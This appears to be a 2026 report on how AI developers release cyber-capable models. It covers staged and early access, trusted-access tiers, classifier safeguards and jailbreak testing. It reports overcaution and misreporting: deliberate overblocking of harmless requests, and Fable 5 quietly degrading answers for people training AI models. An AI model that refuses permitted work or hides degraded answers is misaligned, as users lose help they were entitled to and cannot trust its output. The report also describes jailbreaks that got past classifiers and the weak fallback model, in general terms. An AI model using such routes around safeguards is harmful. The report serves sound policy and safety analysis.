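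That gap mattered in 2026. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, but it announced the rewrite only on 18 August, after it could no longer rule out that level for Astra. It appears to have released Astra before publishing a new version. It also continued some of Astra's development during those weeks, although it had promised to halt until it had specified suitable safeguards. OpenAI could reply that it paused the work that did not meet its new security rules, and that on 7 August it had only failed to rule out the Critical level, but it was still writing the standard while deciding whether Astra met it.

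OpenAI's chief defence of rewriting its safety rules is that the old ones no longer fit. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that most of the framework dated from 2023 and that the company described the changes as a general tightening of standards. Some changes were certainly stricter and needed a lot of computing power. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much as the work it monitored. The law now limits some of OpenAI's freedom to rewrite its rules. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework that explains how its practices align with requirements in California and the European Union.

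The third objection is that companies can use each release to justify the next if they judge releases by marginal risk. Suppose two companies take turns releasing models, and each accepts a release if it adds no more than, say, 10% to the risk from the models already out.

| Release | Total risk (start = 100) | Increase over the previous release | Increase over the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's first model | 110 | 10% | 10% |
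| B's first model | 121 | 10% | 21% |
| A's second model | 133 | 10% | 33% |
| B's second model | 146 | 10% | 46% |
| A's third model | 161 | 10% | 61% |

Every release passes the test, but after eight releases the risk has more than doubled. Williams and colleagues call this the "boiling frog" problem. A 25% limit on the total increase in risk from the starting point would have stopped the series at A's second model. This can happen even if every company is careful and honest, since each is right that its own contribution is small.

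Developers reply that costly protections achieve little if attackers can use another company's model. OpenAI's clause also requires it to announce any relaxation of its protections, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the competitor. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism anyway. The conditions would prevent OpenAI from becoming the least careful developer, but it could still weaken its protections to near that developer's level.

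In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI based its case on the model's safeguards and did not rely on the clause. Astra was also more than a small step, solving two and a half times as many of Irregular's FrontierCyber challenges as Sol. But Astra is now part of the baseline for other developers, so a competitor with an equally capable model could argue that releasing it adds little. The fair comparison would be with what Astra's ordinary customers can get it to do, because OpenAI withheld the model's strongest cyber uses from them.

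## Early access for named partners and verified users

A developer can let a few people use a model before everyone else, either to learn what it can do or to give those people an advantage. OpenAI staged the release of GPT-2 in 2019 for the first reason. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI gave defenders early access to their strongest cyber models mainly for the second, hoping they would repair important software before attackers had anything as good.

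### GPT-2 in four sizes

GPT-2 is a language model that continues whatever text a user gives it. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 but published only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters. OpenAI worried that people would use larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media, according to its report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019). It published a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November.

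OpenAI published the weights each time, so it could not withdraw a version. It could only watch how people used that version and decide whether to publish the next. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes the aim as allowing time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt. Meanwhile, four research groups studied the full model privately.

One group at Cornell University tested whether readers found GPT-2's writing credible. In one experiment, 72% of readers judged its news articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles, although a person had picked some of the better GPT-2 samples. In a later survey, readers rated the 355-million-parameter version 6.07 out of 10 for credibility, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI cited the small increase between the last two as a reason to release the full model.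 Another group at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could train GPT-2 further to produce propaganda for their own ideology.

OpenAI also built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's text, too low a rate for a website to rely on. OpenAI thought a working system would need accuracy of 99.9% to 99.99%. Suppose a site checks a million posts, of which 10,000 are machine-written, using a detector that is right 95% of the time on both human and machine text. It would catch 9,500 machine-written posts but also flag 49,500 human-written ones, so about five out of six flags would be wrong. At 99.9% accuracy, it would wrongly flag only 990.

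By November OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. It's hard to know whether the delay helped prevent it, because spammers may have found the model's writing too unreliable. Delaying release also became less effective as others built similar models. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chip company Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. OpenAI finished the schedule partly to give other developers a complete example of a staged release. According to MIT Technology Review, OpenAI had already concluded in its August report that both the stages and the research partnerships were worth repeating.

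The nine months produced useful research but did little to protect anyone from fake text, because there was no equivalent of a software patch to install. Early access is more promising in cybersecurity, where a defender who finds a flaw first can often fix it.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. It gave the model to roughly 50 organisations through Project Glasswing, a programme for securing widely used software, and offered up to $100 million in usage credits. The partners used the model mostly on their own code. Anthropic also used it to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, which volunteers often maintain.

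Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that after the first month, most partners had each found hundreds of flaws that they rated high or critical, the two most serious levels, and that together they had found more than 10,000. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier Claude model.

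Anthropic published more detail about the open-source results. Mythos Preview reported 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. By late May, human reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They confirmed that 1,587 (91%) were real, but agreed with the high or critical rating for only 1,094 (62%). One confirmed flaw was in wolfSSL, an encryption library used by billions of devices. An attacker could have used the flaw to forge a website's certificate and run a convincing copy of a bank's site. Anthropic published no such breakdown for the partners' 10,000 findings, so it's unclear how many the same review would confirm.

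On 2 June Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries to join Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water, healthcare and communications. It estimated that, for most partners, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet developed the safeguards needed for a general release.

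A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5, its public model of the same class. Either the work on safeguards was much closer to finished than the statement implied, or Anthropic accepted safeguards that fell short of what it had described. By then, Glasswing partners had had access to Mythos Preview for 63 days. Researchers conventionally give a software maker 90 days before publishing a flaw they have found, so even a flaw reported on the programme's first day was still within that period.

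### How far ahead Mythos Preview was

Some security experts suspected that Anthropic was exaggerating. In June, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It assessed Mythos’ skill at finding flaws separately from its skill at writing exploits for them.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen exploit benchmarks into a single index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released about two weeks later, was about three months ahead. The two models had looked equal in some early comparisons because, according to Epoch AI, testers had sometimes used an earlier version of Mythos Preview, and both models scored close to the maximum on several of the older tests. Britain's AI Security Institute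 also tested Mythos Preview and, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, called it a step up at a time when AI's cyber performance was already improving rapidly.

The evidence on finding flaws was more mixed. Across 21 large organisations, newly recorded high-severity and critical flaws were 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above in May. But spending on the search had also risen sharply, so earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had paid to run them as widely. AISLE, a security startup, reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased.

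The best available comparison between Mythos Preview and earlier tools on the same code comes from curl, a file-transfer program that other AI scanners had already examined heavily. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model found more advanced problems than earlier tools had. However, curl is only one project, and it had been checked unusually well.

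Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was much better at exploiting flaws, and that its improvement in finding them was mostly fewer false alarms and better judgement of severity, which help because human reviewers are scarce. This doesn't contradict Anthropic's totals. The 10,000 flaws are still good evidence that the programme was productive, but given Epoch AI's conclusion, they are weaker evidence that only Mythos Preview could have found them.

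By withholding Mythos Preview, Anthropic kept attackers from using its skill at turning a flaw into a working attack. The restriction probably gave less protection against attackers finding flaws, since they could already use other models for that.

### When a head start is long enough

A head start is the time in which defenders have a capability and attackers do not. It protects the users of a piece of software only if it lasts longer than the whole job of repairing a flaw:

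**H > F + R + I**

H is the head start; F is the time to find the flaw; R is the time to confirm, report and repair it; and I is the time users take to install the repair. The figures below are invented. They compare a web browser that updates itself with a software library built into hospital equipment, where each manufacturer must test the new version and each hospital must schedule the update.

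| | Browser | Library in hospital equipment |
|---|---|---|
| F: find the flaw | 10 days | 10 days |
| R: confirm, report and repair it | 20 days | 90 days |
| I: install the repair on most machines | 30 days | 250 days |
| Total | 60 days | 350 days |
| H: head start | 180 days | 180 days |
| Result | Holds, with 120 days to spare | Fails, leaving 170 days of exposure |

A better model shortens F, which is already the smallest number in both columns. Even if the model found the library's flaw instantly, the total would still be 340 days. Finding many flaws at once can also lengthen R, because the same few people have to handle them all.

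The real value of H is uncertain. On 2 June, Anthropic said it expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, and warned that those companies could release them without safeguards. The head start would then end between December 2026 and June 2027, about 8 to 14 months after the first partners got access. If H is 14 months, even the hospital library would be safe in time. If Chinese developers are only 90 days behind American ones, as some of Reuters' sources estimated for cryptography, the browser would still be safe with a month to spare, but the library would be exposed for 260 days. H is effectively zero against an intelligence agency that already has equally good tools.

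Publishing a repair also gives attackers information, because they can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed. They may then not need a powerful model to find the flaw, so researchers usually wait about 45 days after a repair before publishing the details. WannaCry struck two months after Microsoft released a fix, which shows that slow installation can undo the benefit of finding and repairing a flaw quickly.

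Early access may still help when the condition fails. The hospital gets its repair sooner than if the search had started later, so it is exposed for less time. But a developer can't then justify a general release by saying that defenders have had time to prepare.

### How many of the flaws have a fix

Anthropic publishes running totals for the open-source part of this work. The totals include flaws found by all its Claude models but exclude those that Glasswing partners found in their own code. Coopersmith (2026) recorded the totals for 22 May in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for 2 November.

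| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws with a known fix | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |
| Flaws with no known fix | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between those dates, the number of reports grew by about 21 a day and the number of fixes by about 3, and the backlog roughly tripled. At that rate of fixing, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear it even if Anthropic sent no more reports.

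That estimate is probably too pessimistic. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an outside check, some at the maintainers' request, and these may include false alarms. Some of the flaws are minor, and a maintainer may reasonably decide not to fix one in code that attackers can't reach. Anthropic may also miss fixes that maintainers don't announce. For the most serious flaws, the fix rate in May was 14% (75 fixes for 530 reports).

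In May Anthropic partly blamed the low numbers on timing, since most reports were less than 90 days old. That explanation no longer holds for the spring reports. Even if all 629 fixes were for flaws reported by 22 May, about 60% of those flaws would have had no known fix more than five months later. The true share may be somewhat lower because Anthropic has since removed some duplicate reports from its totals (*About this dashboard*, 2026). Anthropic also reported that a serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average, but that average must leave out flaws that no one had fixed.

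Maintainers had already told Anthropic in May that they were overloaded, and some asked it to slow down. Reviewers were short of time too. By November, outside firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws, but Anthropic had sent maintainers only 1,862 of the reports those firms reviewed. Part of the gap is duplicates, and part is real flaws that no one has written up yet.

Companies repairing their own code did much better. Mozilla fixed all 271 of the Firefox flaws it counted. Customers of Claude Security, an Anthropic tool that scans code and suggests repairs, fixed over 2,100 flaws in the first three weeks using a weaker, public model. These companies had staff to do the work and didn't need anyone else's permission. The head start was therefore probably long enough to fix much of the software that large companies own and update automatically, but too short for much of the open-source code they build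 on.

Outsiders could check very little of this at first. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) found it strange that almost none of the flaws had a fix, and called Anthropic's refusal to release details "a big problem". VulnCheck, which tracks software flaws, noted that the one flaw Anthropic had identified publicly in its first announcement was missing from its list of findings.

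Because the flaws hadn't been fixed, Anthropic published a hash, or fingerprint, of each finding instead of the details. When Anthropic later reveals a finding, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the company hasn't changed its description. By November the list had 7,349 entries, including the missing flaw. A hash shows that Anthropic had written down a finding by a certain date, but not that an unpublished finding is real or serious, so readers have to take the largest totals on trust until the details come out.

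### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, two months before Glasswing, for people who could prove who they were. In *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), OpenAI explained that a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code" could come from the owner or from a thief. Blocking all such requests had got in the way of honest work. OpenAI therefore used information about the person as well as the request. Individuals could verify their identity by submitting a photo of a government ID, which the company Persona processed (Willison).

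By April the programme was expanding to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI criticised choosing defenders one by one, roughly as Anthropic had done a week earlier. *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) says OpenAI does not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". The company wanted objective criteria and automated checks. But it too began with a limited group of vetted companies and researchers when it released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a new model that can analyse compiled programs without their source code.

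By May there were three levels of access. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares them using a known flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refused to write an exploit for the flaw and offered to write a program that checks for vulnerable versions. For a verified user, the same model wrote the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to try it on, but refused to run the attack against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, the third level, prepared the live attack and tested it on a local server.

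OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less, and did not expect it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. The access levels therefore differed more in what users could ask for than in how capable the model was. OpenAI prohibited even verified users from stealing passwords, deploying malicious software or attacking other people's systems.

### Daybreak Blue and Red

In August OpenAI reorganised this access into two levels within Daybreak, its range of cybersecurity products. Blue is for defensive work such as reviewing code, analysing malware and checking fixes. Red is for authorised attacks on a client's systems and for research that involves writing exploits. Jungco (2026) reported in *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Security Testing* that Red also came with a new model, GPT-5.6-Cyber.

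Individuals aged 18 or over can apply for Blue. Organisations can apply for either level, but an administrator must submit the application. OpenAI may ask for proof of identity and for details of the organisation, its security skills, its planned work and the account it will use. It also considers whether the applicant could strengthen security for others. Approval isn't automatic, and signing a contract doesn't guarantee it. The table shows what each level unlocks under OpenAI's rules as of late 2026.

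| Model | Any customer | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the user's organisation also has Red | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
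| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Only with separate approval |

Approval takes effect only after an administrator turns on Daybreak for specific staff or projects. Users may test only systems that they own or have explicit permission to test, and they can't pass their access on to customers.

The table also shows the newest models becoming less accessible to individuals. An independent researcher with Blue gets fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol, but gets the same answers as any other customer from GPT-6.2 Astra. Individuals can't apply for Red, although OpenAI has made a few exceptions. This departs sharply from the April principle that OpenAI should not decide centrally who gets to defend themselves. OpenAI could reply that it had always tied access to risk and that the models had become more dangerous, which its own tests support.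 Still, it now selects users in much the same way as Anthropic.

OpenAI reserves its strongest security model for an even smaller group. It released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra tuned for security work, to selected Red customers on 5 November and plans to extend it to the others. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that, in the company's tests, the model wrote working exploits for 948 known Linux flaws, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found 81 new high-severity flaws in Firefox. The Linux figures are OpenAI's own, but Mozilla partly confirmed the Firefox result by rating the flaws' severity and beginning to release fixes.

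Customers must also meet stricter security requirements to use GPT-6 Cyber. For example, they can connect through OpenAI's API only from network addresses approved in advance, which makes a stolen password or key much less useful.

Anthropic has moved towards OpenAI's approach over the same period. In the spring it started a Cyber Verification Program, which let security professionals apply to use its public models with some cyber safeguards removed. By November security teams could also apply through the program for access to Mythos 5.2, so they no longer had to wait for Anthropic to pick them as partners.

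### Which defenders should come first

*Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, describes Glasswing as a "differential access" programme. Differential access means shaping who can use an AI system's cyber abilities so that defenders gain more from them than attackers do. As well as restricting access, a developer may need to train, fund or otherwise help defenders who would not adopt the tools on their own.

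It has three main forms, and the right one depends mostly on how capable the system is:

- **Promote access.** The developer makes the system widely available and encourages defenders to use it. This suits abilities that add little to what attackers already have.
- **Manage access.** The developer checks users and gives more to those it trusts more. This reaches many defenders, but it is complicated to run.
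- **Deny by default.** Only a few selected defenders get the system. This suits abilities that would give an ordinary criminal the power of a state.

Anthropic offers Claude Security to business customers generally. Trusted Access began as a program for verified users, and Glasswing began as one for named partners. A developer can use all three forms of access at once for different models, as Anthropic and OpenAI now do.

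A developer can choose among defenders by considering how much other people depend on an organisation (its criticality) and how well it could use and protect the model (its maturity). "Keystone defenders" score high on both. They include the makers of operating systems, large cloud companies and government cyber agencies, and a repair by one of them can protect millions of customers. "Low-maturity critical actors", such as many water and energy companies, are just as critical but often have old equipment and few specialists. Giving the model to the security firms that serve them can be more effective. "Force multipliers" are independent researchers, universities and others who aren't critical themselves but are good at finding flaws in software that everyone uses.

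The first Glasswing partners were mostly keystone defenders, and the June expansion added more critical infrastructure. Force multipliers are numerous and hard to supervise, so under a managed scheme they would probably be among the first to lose access when a model becomes much more capable. Daybreak's treatment of individuals fits this pattern. The drawback is that some of the people best at finding flaws have to work with weaker tools.

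### Large firms first

Critics of named-partner schemes object that the companies already best able to defend themselves get help before anyone else. IAPS wrote in April that Glasswing limited Mythos to "a few major technology companies". Supporters usually reply that small organisations run large companies' software, so fixing a flaw in Windows or Firefox fixes it for a village school as well.

This is true of the software, but attackers often get in through a weak password or a badly configured network, which no update from a software company will fix. In the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel along the US East Coast, the attackers used a remote-access account that had no second login check. Organisations with this kind of weakness need someone to examine their particular systems. Under one proposal, a government or developer would keep the powerful model to itself and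 use it to run simulated attacks for organisations that ask, so that they learn their weaknesses without holding the tool.

Joining late also makes the head-start condition harder to meet. An organisation that joined Glasswing on 2 June had 56 fewer days than the first partners, so if the head start was 180 days, it had 124 left. That is still enough time to update a browser, but not enough for a water company that needs six months to update its pumps. Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, while Glasswing had about 200 members after the expansion.

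### Small maintainers and foreign partners last

Volunteer maintainers have a different complaint, because Glasswing brought most of them extra work without extra help. A large partner uses the model itself and decides what to fix first, while a maintainer may receive dozens of reports from a company they have never dealt with. Sending a repair with each report would help, and by June many partners were using Mythos Preview to write repairs. However, the OSS-CRS team found that many AI-written repairs are wrong, so a maintainer still has to check them.

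Anthropic is working with Alpha-Omega, an open-source security project, to help maintainers sort through reports. OpenAI had given free security scanning to more than 1,000 open-source projects by April. These efforts are worthwhile, but the backlog grew throughout the summer, so they have not yet been large enough. Paying maintainers for their time might do more good than getting better at finding flaws.

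Foreign organisations have less secure access than American ones, even after they are admitted. Anthropic's June expansion covered more than 15 countries, and the company said it wanted to go much further. Ten days later the US government's export order cut off everyone's access to Mythos 5, and Anthropic restored it first to a set of US organisations that the government had approved. A foreign hospital or bank that builds its defences around such a model has to plan for losing it suddenly. The security argument for including foreign partners is still strong, because American companies use software written all over the world.

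### Identity does not prove intent

A government ID shows who someone is. It doesn't show what they plan to do, or whether the website they want to test belongs to them. An honest employee's account can also fall into the wrong hands. The more users a developer approves, the more likely it is that at least one will cause trouble. Suppose that one approved account in a thousand is malicious or stolen, independently of the others:

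| Approved accounts | Chance that at least one is bad |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5% |
| 200 | 18% |
| 5,000 | 99% |

A developer with thousands of users has to assume that some are malicious and limit what each user can do. This is a good reason to keep the most dangerous models within a small group, even if identity checks work well.

OpenAI replies that identity checks are only one of several protections. A verified attacker has given up anonymity, so misuse is riskier for them than for someone with a throwaway account. Since June, OpenAI has required individuals who use its most permissive models to have logins that resist phishing, in which attackers trick people into revealing their passwords. It also monitors for misuse and still blocks some requests. Monitoring is harder when OpenAI has agreed not to store a customer's data, and such customers need a separate safety system before they can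 use GPT-6 Cyber.

OpenAI says in its *GPT‑6 Cyber* announcement that it also trained the model to stay within the limits a researcher sets for a test. This should prevent accidents, such as a test that spreads to a neighbouring company's network. It helps less against users who lie about which systems they have permission to attack. To guard against such lies, OpenAI would need evidence from the system's owner, but its published rules mostly leave users responsible for having permission.

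### Who chooses

Under both schemes, the developer decides who gets access. It may favour paying customers, or be slow to admit researchers who might embarrass it. In 2021, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* proposed a neutral "staged release board" to choose who got early access, so that auditors would not fear losing access after publishing unflattering results.

A board would need people able to judge security skills and would take time to set up, a drawback when a head start may last only a few months. It could also become a target for lobbying. But it would be particularly useful for the disputed questions about Glasswing. Epoch AI had to rely on public evidence and couldn't separate the model's skill from the money spent on running it. A board could have given an independent team both Mythos Preview and an older model, with the same budget and the same code to search.

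## Releasing a model with its dangerous uses blocked

Early-access programmes leave out nearly everyone. Anthropic could sell the model behind Claude Mythos 5 to the public as Claude Fable 5 because Fable 5 has filters that stop it from answering certain requests. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same price. The filters are separate from the model, so Anthropic can lift them for one subject and keep them for another. At launch, Anthropic planned a version for biology researchers that removed the limits on biology and chemistry but kept the ones on hacking.

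### How a request passes through the safeguards

Anthropic sorted cyber requests into three classes for Mythos Preview. It uses four for Fable 5 and has published long lists of what belongs in each.

| Class | Examples | What the classifiers are meant to do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits, testing a network by breaking in, finding flaws that other public models would miss | Block, until Anthropic can better confirm who is asking |
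| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many, but block a large share as a precaution |
| Benign | Debugging, installing fixes, analysing malicious software | Allow |

The line between the two middle classes depends partly on what other companies' models can do. Searching for a flaw is low-risk if widely available models would also find it and high-risk otherwise, so more searches should count as low-risk as those models improve.

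Suppose a customer asks Fable 5 to write an exploit for a flaw in a web server. Anthropic has trained the model to decline dangerous requests, but this training sometimes fails. The model may misclassify the request as legitimate work, or the customer may use a jailbreak, a prompting technique that gets past a model's safeguards.

The next layer consists of safety classifiers, which check both the request and the model's reply. If a classifier detects exploit writing, it stops Fable 5 from responding. Anthropic's chat and coding products then pass the request to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and tell the customer. Companies that build their own software on Fable 5 receive a refusal that identifies the classifier responsible, and they can have the request retried on another model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*.

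Passing a request to a weaker model is better for honest customers than refusing it, since they still get an answer. But the weaker model can be easier to attack. The blogger paddo (2026) noted in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that every successful attack in Anthropic's own tests of Fable 5.1, the September update, ran on the fallback model. An attacker who wants hacking help gains little from this, because the fallback model, Opus 4.8, is already on public sale.

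The last layer checks conversations after the model has answered. Anthropic keeps 30 days of traffic, which helps it spot attacks spread over many requests that each look harmless. Since June it has also asked Claude, after each answer, whether the conversation may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves and how urgently a person should look at it. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reported that on Fable 5 this method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. That comparison can't count misuse that both systems miss, but the method uncovered some large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed.

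OpenAI uses similar layers and also adjusts the model's behavior based on an account's record. OpenAI says Astra refuses a broader range of security questions from accounts the company considers higher-risk.

### Blocking harmless requests on purpose

No classifier separates good requests from bad ones perfectly. Anthropic therefore sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer dangerous ones get through. It calls this deliberate overblocking the safety margin. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the margin was much larger for Fable 5 than in any earlier launch.

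A wider margin wrongly flags many more legitimate requests for each extra malicious one it catches, because malicious requests are rare, as machine-written posts were in the GPT-2 example. To use invented figures, suppose customers send a million cyber requests, of which 0.1% are malicious. With a narrow margin, the classifier catches 99% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 5% of the legitimate ones. With a wide margin, it catches 99.9% and wrongly flags 10%. The wide margin therefore catches 9 more malicious requests and wrongly flags 49,950 more legitimate ones.

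| | Narrow margin | Wide margin |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious requests stopped | 990 | 999 |
| Malicious requests missed | 10 | 1 |
| Harmless requests blocked | 49,950 | 99,900 |

Even with the narrow margin, only about one blocked request in 51 is malicious. Widening the margin stops nine more malicious requests but blocks 5,550 more harmless ones for each. That might be a good trade if one of the nine would have led to an attack on a hospital, but it's a poor one if all nine customers could have got the same help from another model.

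Anthropic reported at launch that the safeguards intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure covers every subject and doesn't separate mistaken interventions from correct ones. Some were clearly mistakes. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that in the first days, the question "What is protein?" was enough to send a customer to the weaker model. Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points below Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of general computer work, because the cyber safeguards intervened in tasks unrelated to hacking.

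Customers can at least work around a block they know about. But when people wanted help training advanced AI models, Anthropic at first made Fable 5's answers worse without telling them. Critics objected that they could no longer trust the model's answers, and within days Anthropic began visibly handing these requests to Opus 4.8 instead.

### What the tests measured

Anthropic's launch tests varied a lot in difficulty. In the easiest, the hand-over was switched off and nobody tried to get around the safeguards. Fable 5 made no progress on any of the cyber tasks, which shows that the classifiers recognised ordinary hacking requests but doesn't show that they could resist a determined attacker. An outside partner then tried harmful requests one at a time, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none of them.

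Anthropic tested Fable 5 against longer attacks, which are harder to resist. An automated attacker worked for up to 400 turns, restarting or backtracking whenever the safeguards blocked it. Fable 5 resisted better than Anthropic's earlier public models. Most of the tasks were simple, though, and Anthropic had not yet seen a jailbreak succeed on more complex and realistic ones.

Anthropic worries most about a universal jailbreak, a single technique that unblocks a wide range of harmful uses. Outside researchers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for one in return for rewards and didn't find any, but Britain's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief first round of testing. This suggests that hours spent are a poor measure of how thoroughly people have tested a safeguard, because a skilled team can get further in less time.

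Later in June, Amazon researchers reported a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The report led to the government order that took the model offline. Anthropic found that weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

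The 99% figure applies to one technique that Anthropic already knew about, so it doesn't show how well the classifier would handle a new one. The classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. Users had already complained that Fable 5 was too restrictive, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*.

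Some critics thought Anthropic should not have had to block the behaviour. Willison (2026) quoted one who argued that the prompts had worked because they were defensive requests, and that no one could remove the ability without making the model worse at fixing bugs. Anthropic seems to have accepted part of this argument. When it released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, it let all customers use the model to look for vulnerabilities in source code but still blocked exploits.

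On OpenAI's own set of cyber jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI credits new training techniques and lists this as an improvement in the model itself, so a request that Astra accepts should still have to get past the classifiers. The 91.5% isn't comparable with Anthropic's 99% for Fable, because OpenAI measured refusals across a set of attacks, while Anthropic measured how reliably its safeguards blocked a single known attack.

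Fable 5.1 was better at hacking than Fable 5, so Anthropic again chose a wide safety margin. Fable 5.1's classifiers still made fewer mistakes than Fable 5's had at launch, but they intervened more often than those on Opus 5, a less capable public model. Anthropic had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak.

Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November. In early testing, Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1, with about 60% fewer in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026). Fewer blocks help customers, but a company can always achieve that by making a classifier more lenient. The important claim is therefore that the safeguards are as robust as before, and outsiders mostly have to take Anthropic's word for it.

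The best independent comparison is from July, before these updates. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI safeguards, measured how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four leading models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reported that the safeguards on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the tests, while those on xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be broken for under $300. Layered safeguards can evidently make a model much harder to misuse. The gap also gives some support to developers who point out that attackers can switch to a less protected model.

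### A common scale for jailbreaks

Governments and developers had no agreed way to judge how serious the Amazon finding was. After the shutdown, Anthropic drafted a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

The draft scores a jailbreak on four criteria. Suppose a tester gets a model to write a working exploit for one flaw in the software that controls a power grid. Without the model, even experts would need months to write it. The jailbreak takes great skill and dozens of attempts, and the tester tells only the developer about it.

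| Criterion | What it measures | Score in the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | 4, the maximum, because it greatly speeds up experts and the consequences could be severe |
| Breadth | How many targets or kinds of attack it works for | 0, because it works for a single flaw |
| Ease of weaponisation | How little skill and effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack | Low |
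| Discoverability | How easily attackers can obtain the technique | 0, because a trusted person is keeping it confidential |

The sum of the scores sets a starting level, which reviewers can raise but not lower. They might well raise it here, because the draft allows for cases where a single output is dangerous enough by itself. If someone posts the technique online, discoverability goes to its maximum and the total rises, even though the model hasn't changed. If ordinary public models can later write the same exploit, capability gain drops to 0, which ends the scoring and gives the jailbreak level 0 regardless of the other criteria.

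Anthropic makes the same point with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software. The flaw became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that revealed it then, when no other tool could find it, would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score 0 today because every scanner detects the flaw.

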